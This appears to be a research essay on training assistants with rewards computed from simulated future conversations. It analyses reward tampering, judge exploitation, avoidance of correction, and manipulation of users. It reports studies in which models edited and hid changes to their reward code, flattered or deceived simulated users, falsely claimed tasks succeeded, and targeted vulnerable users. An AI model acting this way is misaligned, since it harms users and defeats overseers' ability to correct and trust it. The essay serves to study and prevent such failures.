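Switching off the test scores higher than the alternative with a window of two turns (2 against 1), but lower with a window of three (−1 against 1.5). In general, the window leads to the wrong choice when a reply's advantage inside it is smaller than its disadvantage afterwards.

The crash comes within the window one turn later, after the assistant has already switched off the test. If the crash is now unavoidable, every candidate reply leads to the same −3, so the crash makes no difference to a method that compares these candidates with each other, and the reply that switched off the test is never penalised. The problem is worse if the assistant can delay the crash by another turn, because a two-turn window will reward the delay.

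Extending the window brings in more of the simulator's errors, and theory rules out large reversals only over a short horizon. A designer could instead add a learned estimate of what happens after the window, but the agent may then exploit errors in that estimate. Longer windows may still be workable. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that much longer rollouts typically improved the performance of simulated robots when combined with larger penalties for uncertainty.

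Wu and colleagues got better results with longer windows, which shows that some benefits arrive late. Their results don't show how often assistants learn replies that cause harm later, because the researchers didn't include tasks designed to reveal such harm. A useful test would be to build in a known harm that occurs just after the window ends and check whether training made the assistant cause it more often.

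However long the window, a scorer that reads only the conversation can't detect an afternoon that the user wasted on bad advice, or harm to someone who took no part in the chat.

### Short conversations and capped penalties

A plain average doesn't favour short conversations either, unless the scorer charges for length. CollabLLM's scorer does, and its penalty has some odd effects.

On math problems, a correct answer adds 1 to the reward, and a further attempt subtracts 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. A 1,000-token attempt is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points. At the untrained model's success rate of 11%, the penalty for any attempt longer than 220 tokens exceeds the expected reward from the answer. If nothing else counted, the assistant would do best to give up on most problems, which is easy because the simulated user ends the chat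 when the assistant seems unable to help.

CollabLLM shows no sign of having learned to give up. Its accuracy rose even as its conversations became shorter. The interactivity rating presumably discourages giving up, but the result depends on how the terms of the reward are balanced, and a developer who removed the interactivity term could get a very different assistant.

The cap has the opposite effect, because attempts made after the first 2,000 tokens add no further penalty. Cutting a conversation from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 raises the reward by 0.5, but cutting it from 3,400 to 2,400 doesn't change the reward.

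The cap also rewards variation in length. A conversation that always takes 2,000 tokens incurs a penalty of 1. One with an equal chance of taking 1,000 or 3,000 tokens has the same average length, but its average penalty is only 0.75. Here the reward favours the *less* predictable future, even though the trainer takes a plain average of the scores.

These effects follow from the formula, but nobody has isolated them in a trained assistant. An easy test would be to train one assistant with the cap and another without it, then compare how long their conversations last and how often each assistant gives up.

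### Judges that overrate some replies

An error in the scorer, like one in the world model, matters only if it changes which reply wins. This happens when the scorer overrates one reply's futures more than another's, by a margin larger than any real difference in quality.

The clearest evidence comes from training a model to imitate people. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model to write the next line of an everyday conversation. A judge model compared each attempt with the person's real line, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information in the real line.

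The judge's scores rose steadily during training, reaching about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model could reason before answering. Meanwhile, the model got worse at predicting people. The table shows the average log-probability each version gave to real human lines (closer to zero is better) and how often two annotators preferred the model's line to the real one in a test of 100 conversations.

| Training | Log-probability of real lines | Preferred to the real line (%) |
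|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.50 |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0 |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0 |
| Imitating real lines | −1.72 | 47.25 |
| Predicting real lines, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75 |

The models trained on the judge's score wrote very long replies, confirmed details unnecessarily, asked superfluous questions and repeated earlier lines word for word. They also put several alternative replies in parentheses. The judge checked whether the reply contained all the information in the real line, so offering several guesses improved the odds that one would match.

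Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some simpler tricks and tried rewarding suitable lengths, but the model learned others. Reasoning before answering made the model better at whatever the training rewarded, so it made the problem worse when the judge supplied the reward but helped when the reward depended on predicting the real line.

Testing the judge beforehand didn't prevent any of this. Gandhi and colleagues considered four measures and kept the two on which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed best with people (correlations above 0.5). The small judge used in training also agreed fairly well with Opus 4.5 on both. But these checks used ordinary replies, and training then produced very different ones. The tricks worked less well on Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training.

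The experiment scored single replies and simulated no futures, so it is evidence about judges in general rather than lookahead rewards. The judge's task was, if anything, easier than most, because it was given the real line. CollabLLM's judge has no correct answer to compare against when it rates how interactive an assistant was. It is also supposed to give high marks for asking questions, so the superfluous questions in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment are especially relevant to it.

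Simulating the future might expose some of these tricks. A realistic simulated user would complain about a rambling reply or give up, and the later conversation would score badly. But this works only if the simulated user reacts this way and the judge detects it. If the simulated user tolerates rambling, a longer rollout only adds more text that the judge may overrate.

### Users who always know what they want

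CollabLLM's scorer compares the assistant's work with a reference that the simulated user has in mind from the start. This makes asking questions look more useful than it would be with many real users. A person who is still undecided might invent a preference just to answer a question.

The scorer also can't reward an assistant for helping someone change their mind. Suppose a user asks for a cover letter, and a good conversation would persuade them that the job isn't worth applying for. If the reference is a finished cover letter, a polished letter for the wrong job gets the full score for task success and that conversation gets none. A designer can include simulated users whose goals change, as *MIMESIS* does, but must then decide which version of the goal to score against.

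## Does scoring simulated futures remove the incentive to tamper with the reward?

In the failures described so far, the agent doesn't change the process that produces its reward. A negotiating agent that repeats a demand until its simulated partner gives in is exploiting a fixed simulator. In reward tampering, the agent does change that process, for example by editing the scorer's code or influencing the data used to train it.

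A lookahead reward may discourage tampering if the trainer grades simulated futures with a protected copy of the original scorer. Suppose a coding agent can either fix a user's bug or overwrite its scorer with a program that always returns 1. If the new program supplies the reward, overwriting earns 1, while fixing the bug might earn 0.8. If the protected copy grades the simulated futures instead, overwriting might earn only 0.1 because the simulated user still has the bug, so the agent learns to fix bugs.

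This argument is more than twenty years old. It works only under certain conditions, and some common ways of training break them.

### Finding incentives with a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows which parts of a situation affect which others. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for its reward and a circle for anything else. Arrows point from causes to effects.

Suppose a coding agent can edit any file in the project and earns a point for every test its program passes. The diagram has a square for the agent's edits, circles for the program, the tests and the change log, and a diamond for the reward. Arrows run from the edits to all three circles, and from the program and the tests to the reward. No arrow leaves the change log.

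An agent has a control incentive towards a variable when controlling it could raise the agent's reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this more precisely. The agent has a control incentive towards the tests, for example, if its decision could change the expected reward through its effect on the tests alone. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The coding agent may therefore have an incentive to control the program, as the designer intended, and also the tests, but it has none towards the change log.

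A complete chain is necessary for an incentive but doesn't guarantee one. For example, if the program already passes every test, the AI gains nothing by weakening the tests. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

An agent can do damage even without an incentive to, as when the coding agent deletes the change log just to free disk space. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) therefore argue that removing an incentive makes a variable safe only if the variable is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut under random fumbling. The change log is not stable if any clean-up can delete it.

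### Judging the future by the present reward function

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the function that measures its success. The program makes a change only after proving that the change is useful according to its current function, so it could adopt a new goal only if doing so were better by the old one.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in its text interface lets the agent replace its reward function with one that always returns 1.

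With a discount factor of 0.9, the replacement gives a total reward of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If good chess averages 0.5 per step, its total is 5, so an agent that counts reward from whatever function it has in the future will make the change. But an agent that gets full marks for any move has no reason to play well, so after the change it might average only 0.1 per step under the original function. Judged by that function, the change gives a total of 1, compared with 5 for good chess.

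In symbols, an ordinary agent maximises

R(s₁; θ₁) + R(s₂; θ₂) + …

where s₁ and s₂ are later situations, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the reward functions in force at those times. An agent that judges the future by its present function, θ₀, instead maximises

R(s₁; θ₀) + R(s₂; θ₀) + …

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function) in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that such an agent will make only changes to itself that are harmless by its original standard, provided it also correctly predicts how those changes will affect its later behaviour. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier version of the result, for an agent that changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement.

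### Why one version resists correction

Preserving a reward function helps only if the function is correct. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two switches that flip the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1.

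| Agent | Behaviour towards the user and switches | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Sets both values to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids both | Rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores later changes to it | Passes the user, leaves the switches alone | Diamonds |

An agent that plans for changes to its reward function predicts that it will start collecting diamonds after meeting the user. Its current function rewards rocks, so avoiding the user scores higher. In the diagram, a chain runs from the current action to the later reward function, then to the later actions, the contents of the goal area and the reward.

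An agent that ignores changes to its reward function plans as if it will always choose actions by its present one. This removes the arrow from the later reward function to the later actions, which breaks the chain. The agent has no reason to avoid the user, and it collects diamonds once the user has corrected it. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, so which version is better depends on whether accidents or uncorrected mistakes are the greater danger.

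A lookahead reward usually resembles the version that accepts correction. Its rollouts use a fixed continuation policy, so retraining never changes how the simulated assistant behaves, and preventing retraining does not raise the score. If the simulation included the developers and the effects of their corrections, a long enough rollout could give a low score to any action that leads them to correct the assistant.

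The proofs also depend on assumptions about the reward function:

- It affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, the agent might gain by changing it to look more cooperative.
- The reward at each step depends on the situation, and not directly on which reward function is in force at the time.
- It carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, an agent that plans for changes might tamper with it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

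Only the agent that plans for changes needs the last assumption. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that all three are easy to miss unless you draw the diagram.

### Faking the evidence

An agent can feed its reward function false information without changing the function. The chess agent might alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination and stops driving.

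In the second grid game, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. By visiting a certain square, it can add fake diamonds to its view. It gets the highest reward by covering all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in trained agents. In its grid world, an agent earned a point for each of two boxes it pushed into a hole, but a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that optimised far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that they could push both in and score twice.

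One remedy is to compute the reward from everything the agent has seen and done. The reward function can then withhold points from an agent that collected fake diamonds. In principle, this works whenever some fixed strategy reliably completes the task, because the function can reward that strategy and nothing else. In the second grid game, the function would give a reward only if the agent took one step up, went right and then stopped. But a designer who could write such a function could instead program the agent to take those steps.

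As a remedy, Hibbard proposes basing the reward on the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens may later clear the lens, so it will predict its future observations better if its model tracks the real diamonds. A scorer that uses the model's estimate of where the diamonds are would then give no credit for fakes.

Scoring simulated futures requires a scorer that can interpret the agent's model. Suppose one model stores 90% confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A scorer built for the original model would reward the opposite behaviour after retraining. The agent may therefore have an incentive to prevent changes to its model, even improvements, but only if it considers such changes when planning. The agent must also sometimes observe real progress on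 the task, because otherwise nothing trains its model to represent that progress.

A lookahead reward comes from a simulated future, so tampering with real sensors after the simulation starts can't raise it. But the agent can still deceive the simulated user. Suppose an assistant claims to have backed up the user's files when it hasn't, and the simulated user thanks it. A scorer that reads only the conversation might give this future a 1. A scorer that checks whether the simulation contains a backup would give it a 0, but a simulator that only writes the user's messages doesn't track whether a backup exists. CollabLLM's task-success term offers some protection against this kind of deception because it checks the work itself, but its interactivity rating does not.

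### The diagram for a lookahead reward

None of these papers is a general analysis of lookahead rewards. The path analysis below applies their method to a new case and is not a published result.

Suppose the simulator, scorer and continuation policy are frozen, the agent can't reach their code, and the trainer credits each action only with its own lookahead reward. In a causal diagram of this setup, arrows run from the action to the simulated future and from there to the reward. The simulator and scorer also have arrows to the reward, but no arrow runs from the action to either of them. If a real user is present, an arrow runs from the action to the user's later state, and no arrow leaves that state.

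So the agent has control incentives only towards the simulated future and the resulting score, not towards the real user's later state, the simulator or the scorer. A scorer that gave higher scores would increase the agent's reward, but the agent's actions can't change the scorer.

The closest precedent is a proposal by Everitt, Carey and colleagues for a system that recommends posts. The designer rewards the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, rather than real clicks, so the system gains nothing by changing the real user's opinions. However, the model must predict how the original user would respond, unaffected by earlier posts. A rollout of several turns doesn't meet this condition because it deliberately simulates how earlier messages affect the user.

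### Changes that create a path

Three common changes to this set-up can give the agent an incentive to tamper.

| Change | Chain it creates | Does crediting each action only with its own reward break the chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the simulator or scorer on the agent's conversations | Action → conversation → new simulator or scorer → later rewards | Yes, if the trainer scores the action before the retraining |
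| Summing rewards over turns | Action → user's later state → later rewards | Yes, but summing abandons this rule |
| Giving the agent access to code or records | Action → scorer's code or data → the action's own reward | No |

When the trainer sums rewards across turns, an action also gets credit for later rewards. Each later lookahead reward starts from the conversation as it stands by then, so the user's later state affects the action's total reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove more generally that summing rewards gives an agent a control incentive over all later states and rewards. If the trainer also retrains the simulator between those rewards, the action can affect later rewards through the new simulator as well.

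Access to the code is more dangerous because tampering can raise the agent's reward immediately. In the older proposal, the present reward function is fixed before the agent acts, so the agent can't affect it. But a trainer usually computes a lookahead reward after the action. If the agent can edit the scorer before then, the trainer will use the altered version as the "present" scorer. The coding agent in the opening example would then get a reward of 1 for overwriting the scorer. To prevent this, the trainer can run the simulator and scorer on a separate system, using copies that the agent can't edit.

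If the trainer scores an action before retraining the simulator and never credits the action with later rewards, the agent has no control incentive towards the new simulator. But the action still affects later rewards, and another part of the training process may reward that effect.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with a simple prediction task in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. At each step, a program guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so guessing zero for each minimizes the expected error at that step. Guessing more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it removes all the randomness from the other number at the next step. Programs trained only on their error at each step did not learn to do this. When Krueger and colleagues trained several programs in parallel and regularly replaced the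 worst fifth with copies of the best, the programs often learned to make the worse guess to improve their later accuracy.

A developer who trains several assistants, retrains the simulator on their conversations and keeps the assistant with the highest score would be selecting in a similar way. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program between copies of the environment so that it wouldn't benefit from its own earlier effects. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated content recommender.

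Retraining can also distort the reward even when the AI has no incentive to tamper. Suppose half of users are patient and half are impatient. A polite reply scores 0.6 with everyone, while a pushy reply scores 0.8 with patient users and 0.2 with impatient ones, for an average of 0.5, so the AI should prefer polite replies.

But suppose an early version of the assistant is pushy, and 60% of impatient users leave so soon that the developer discards their conversations. Out of 100 users, all 50 patient ones but only 20 of the 50 impatient ones remain in the data. A simulator retrained on this data gives pushy replies an average score of (50 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2)/70 = 0.63, so training now favours pushy replies, even though the trainer never rewarded the assistant for driving anyone away. The developer could prevent this error by keeping the short conversations, but would have to notice that they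 were missing.

### Preventing tampering can make exploitation worse

Freezing the simulator prevents the agent from influencing it, but also prevents the trainer from correcting the simulator's errors. The agent can still exploit those errors, as the Doom controller did with a world model it couldn't alter. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues write that scoring actions with a frozen model's rollouts removes an agent's incentive to coordinate with its future self, but not its incentive to coordinate with the frozen model.

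Regular retraining can remove exploits, as it did for Gul and colleagues, but it also lets the agent's behaviour affect later rewards.

Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. If an assistant writes "this conversation deserves full marks" in a reply and the judge model gives a higher score because of it, this is exploitation, since the judge hasn't changed. If the developer later trains the judge on that conversation and its inflated score, the assistant's behaviour has also influenced the reward process. Whether the assistant had an incentive to influence it depends on whether training credits the reply with the higher scores that follow.

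A developer might try to get the benefits of retraining the simulator without letting the assistant influence the result. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe agents that use whatever reward function would have resulted if a fixed, safe policy had been acting instead. For a lookahead reward, the nearest equivalent is to retrain the simulator only on people's conversations with a fixed assistant. The new assistant then can't influence the data, but the data won't show how people respond to the new assistant's more unusual replies, which is where the simulator is most likely to be wrong.

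It seems more practical to collect conversations with the new assistant but score each action with a simulator and scorer fixed before the action. The developer should also avoid using scores from the retrained simulator to choose between the assistants whose conversations shaped it. These rules remove the direct incentive to tamper. They don't prevent the distortion in the impatient-users example, so the developer still needs to check the simulator against a fresh sample of people.

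### From an incentive to a motive

A control incentive is a property of the training objective. We can use it to identify which behaviour would score well, but a trained model may not have learned that behaviour.

An assistant typically receives no rewards after training, so Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe the agent's goal as "a kind of fiction". They argue that the fiction is still useful because a trained agent will tend to act as if it were maximising the reward from training. The diagram can't test this assumption about how the model generalises.

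Krueger and colleagues point out that an agent may not act on an incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn, other incentives are stronger, or it never discovers the opportunity. For example, an agent that has never tried editing its scorer can't learn from experience that doing so would increase its reward.

A model could also tamper with its reward even if it had no chance to do so in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an advanced AI might later work out that its past rewards all came from a particular mechanism, and behave very differently once it could control that mechanism. This prediction is about systems that can reason about their own training.

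There is some experimental evidence that a model can learn to tamper with its reward after being rewarded for other kinds of cheating. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the part that computed its reward. The model had never trained in this setting, but it edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%) and hid the edit in seven of those. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempts to tamper in 100,000 trials.

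The researchers had designed the tasks to reward dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and given it a hidden scratchpad for planning. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would tamper. Training the model not to flatter users reduced the tampering substantially but didn't eliminate it.

The experiment didn't use lookahead rewards, but it gives developers a reason to worry about exploitation even when the reward process is secure. If training repeatedly rewards an assistant for misleading a simulated user, the assistant might learn a general habit of cheating and later tamper with a reward process it couldn't reach during training. A developer could test for this by training one assistant with an easily fooled simulator and another with a more accurate one, then giving both a chance to edit their scorers.

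## Does a lookahead reward give the agent a reason to influence the user?

An agent that can't tamper with its simulator or scorer can still raise its lookahead reward by changing the simulated user's mind or mood. This doesn't give it a control incentive over real users. But developers want simulated users to resemble real ones, so tactics the agent learns in simulation may also work on real people.

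### A more accurate simulator can make the assistant worse

A lookahead reward favors tricks that fail on people if the simulator is inaccurate, and tricks that work on them if it is accurate, because an accurate simulator reproduces people's weaknesses. The negotiating agents used one such trick when they pretended to want worthless items.

Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks an assistant for its opinion. The assistant can praise the plan or warn about the risk.

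| Simulated users | What the scorer measures | Praise | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually level-headed | Satisfaction at the end of the chat | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Satisfaction at the end of the chat | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | The user's finances a year later | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the scorer measures how satisfied simulated users are, and those users are level-headed enough to see through empty praise, the assistant learns to warn them about bad plans. Real users often enjoy hearing that their plan is brilliant, so with a more realistic simulator the assistant learns to flatter them. If the scorer measures the user's finances instead, the warning scores higher even with the realistic simulator.

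A kind of influence raises the agent's reward only if the simulator predicts that it will work and the scorer gives the result a high score. Unfortunately, predicting a user's finances a year from now is much harder than predicting whether they will thank the agent.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what an assistant learns when its reward is the approval of simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B, which Meta had already given safety training, on four kinds of conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations.

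| Conversation | Why harmful replies earn high ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to drink, gamble or steal, and likes encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip or event | The booking tool always fails, but the user can't see this and dislikes hearing about errors | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | Users who try it have a good experience and may rate later replies higher | To leave out the risks |
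| Politics | The user likes agreement | To agree with extreme views |

A language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by probability, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6 gave 7.2. They combined the ratings across each conversation, treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest.

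The training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), makes replies from the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies from the thumbs-down ones less likely. Unlike DPO, it doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message. Williams and colleagues repeated the cycle with fresh conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme. In one case, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained assistant called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed. Larger models, including Google's Gemma-2-27B, also learned harmful behaviour.

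This wasn't a pure test of lookahead rewards. The therapy and politics conversations ended after a single reply, so there was no future to simulate. The other two kinds of conversation lasted two turns, and every reply in a conversation got the same thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was unstable and the assistant became no more harmful than with one or two turns.

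The results still suggest that looking ahead would help in some cases. Lying about a hotel booking, for example, would score badly if the rollout continued until the user arrived and found no room. In the risky-advice conversations, though, the simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity, so a lookahead reward would credit the assistant for pushing them into it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the set-up is unrealistic.

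### Manipulating only the vulnerable

Most people seeking help with an addiction probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, and the rest rated such replies poorly. The assistant saw a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

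Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This policy earns the most reward because it pleases both groups.

It also makes the problem harder to detect. After training with 2% gameable users, the assistant did no worse than the original model on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Those tests don't include the profiles that trigger the behaviour. A developer who reports an average over all users could also miss it.

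### Safeguards that backfired

The researchers tried mixing ordinary safety training into each cycle. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety training made up three-quarters of the data. But it improved the assistant's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go, which the filter tended to let through.

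The therapy results are more surprising because the assistant learned to give harmful replies even though the filter detected and removed most of them. It had trained only on borderline replies that passed the filter, and apparently generalised from the higher ratings given to the more encouraging ones. A developer who filters out the worst simulated futures could have the same problem if the remaining scores still favour slightly manipulative replies.

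The assistant's stated reasoning is also unsafe to rely on. When the researchers asked a trained model to think before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

### Did the researchers give the answer away?

One critic objected that the assistant hadn't learned to identify vulnerable users, because the profiles told it who was gullible. Carroll, posting as micahcarroll, conceded that this was a poor design choice. But he argued that it probably made manipulation harder to learn, since a model with safety training should take extra care with someone it knows is gullible. The profiles also didn't reveal that these users would reward the assistant for encouraging their bad habits.

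Follow-up experiments support this reply. In one, the user profiles differed only in favourite colour. The assistant learned that users who liked red were gameable and those who liked blue were not, and it learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.

In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

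However, half the users in these follow-ups were gameable, which makes guessing much less risky. If only 2% of users were gameable and the assistant kept the same 75% and 20% rates, then out of 1,000 users it would manipulate 15 of the 20 gameable ones, but also 196 of the other 980. Its total reward would fall unless the gain from each success was more than 13 times the loss from each mistake. The assistant would need to become far more selective for manipulation to increase its reward, and the follow-ups don't show whether it could.

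The critic also suggested that the user and the rater should be different people. That would help against weaknesses that vary between users, because the assistant usually knows nothing about the rater. As Carroll points out, it wouldn't help against weaknesses that everyone shares. For example, nobody who sees only the conversation can tell that a booking failed. A lookahead reward that uses the simulated user's satisfaction gives both roles to the simulated user, so the assistant can learn about its rater from the conversation.

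### Influence that helps people

An assistant has to influence people to be useful. Giving information changes what people believe, a warning may change what they do, and a good question can make them reconsider what they want. Bo and colleagues' emotional-support chatbots are rewarded for improving the simulated user's state of mind.

Manipulation can produce the same results as honest advice. Suppose a user mentions that their car squeals when it slows down, and the assistant wants them to have the brakes checked. It can explain that squealing is a common sign of worn brake pads, or it can invent a safety recall. Either way, the user books a check, the mechanic replaces the pads and the user is grateful. A reward based on the user's final beliefs, actions or satisfaction will be the same for both replies.

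To tell them apart, the scorer has to examine how the assistant changed the user's mind. It has to check whether the assistant's claims were true, whether the assistant left out something the user would have wanted to know, and whether the reply would still have worked if the user had understood what the assistant was doing. Simulating a longer future may expose some lies, but it doesn't answer these questions, because they are about the reply and the user's reasoning.

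### Whose preferences should score the future?

Even a scorer that recognised every lie would face another problem, because people's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that can influence the preferences someone uses to judge it.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original views.

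Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy theories for three turns, and that doing nothing would have scored zero by his original preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to judge such a future:

| Whose preferences count? | Score for three turns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Can reward changing Bob |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | Can reward changing Bob even within one turn |
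| Bob's at the start | −300 | Can lock in his starting views, good or bad |
| Those he would have had without the AI | −300 | Gives up on helping him improve on them |
| Bob's at each moment, with any influence on his preferences forbidden | Forbidden | Often allows only inaction |
| Bob's now, counting only the next turn | −100 for the first turn | Ignores later harm |
| One version of Bob, chosen by the designer | −300 or 300 | The designer has to choose |
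| Every version of Bob, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Forbidden | Often allows only inaction |

Bob's starting preferences seem like the obvious choice here only because we like his starting views. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he changed his mind.

Judging outcomes by a person's starting preferences doesn't always prevent the agent from changing those preferences either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it once he became one. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though becoming a poet changes his preferences and makes him miserable.

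The right answer also depends on facts the scores leave out. Suppose the system gives Bob cooking lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and he hates the first lesson but loves the rest. The scores could be the same, but many people would now think the system had done Bob a favour. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a situation may not be enough to determine which influence is acceptable, even if the designer knows everyone's preferences perfectly.

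The designer of a lookahead reward also makes this choice, knowingly or not. Scoring the simulated user's satisfaction at the end of a rollout is closest to using Bob's final preferences. CollabLLM's task-success score is closer to using his initial ones, since it compares the result with a document fixed in advance.

Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained with a reward similar to a lookahead reward. A developer learns what a user, Charlie, currently likes to hear, then trains the chatbot in simulated conversations to please him as much as possible by that standard. If Charlie currently approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them.

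### Does a shorter window prevent manipulation?

A short window rules out some kinds of influence but encourages others. Carroll and colleagues describe three effects of making an agent look further ahead:

- It can learn forms of influence that take many steps.
- It has more time to recover the cost of influencing someone. At each moment's preferences, converting Bob pays only from the third turn.
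- It can see delayed costs. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less, so it looks best to an agent that considers only the next click.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, so lengthening the window can sometimes reduce unwanted influence.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, show the opposite risk. They trained an agent to make 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing news source, and rewarded it for clicks. The five simulated users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Seeing articles from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on articles from their own.

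With left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out their views. It spent the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and then switched to left-wing ones. It manipulated the right-wing users too, but not the centrist ones.

A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. The strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so showing eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks. If this raises the user's left-wing click rate to the simulation's maximum of 75%, each later left-wing article gains 0.35 clicks, and seven of them make up for the loss. The agent would therefore favor this plan only if its lookahead window covers at least 15 recommendations.

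Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering" and distinguish it from reward tampering, because the agent changes the user while the rule for counting clicks stays the same. They say that an agent exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change people's preferences. Developers could test a lookahead reward for this by training a second assistant with simulated users whose preferences never change, then comparing the two assistants' replies.

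Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation and used a simple learning method that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. Their experiment therefore shows that manipulation can be the best way to earn clicks, but not how often commercial recommenders learn to do this. Carroll notes that most recommenders optimise only for immediate engagement, so they can't plan this kind of manipulation, though they can still learn to use clickbait.

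### Evidence about real people

The experiments with therapy chatbots and news readers used only simulated people. Williams and colleagues claim that the problem extends beyond these experiments, and they cite a user study by Wen and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. It reported that training on human feedback can make models better at misleading the people who check their answers. Carroll and his collaborators later tried to build on that study and asked in a post whether its evidence was valid, so I would not put much weight on it.

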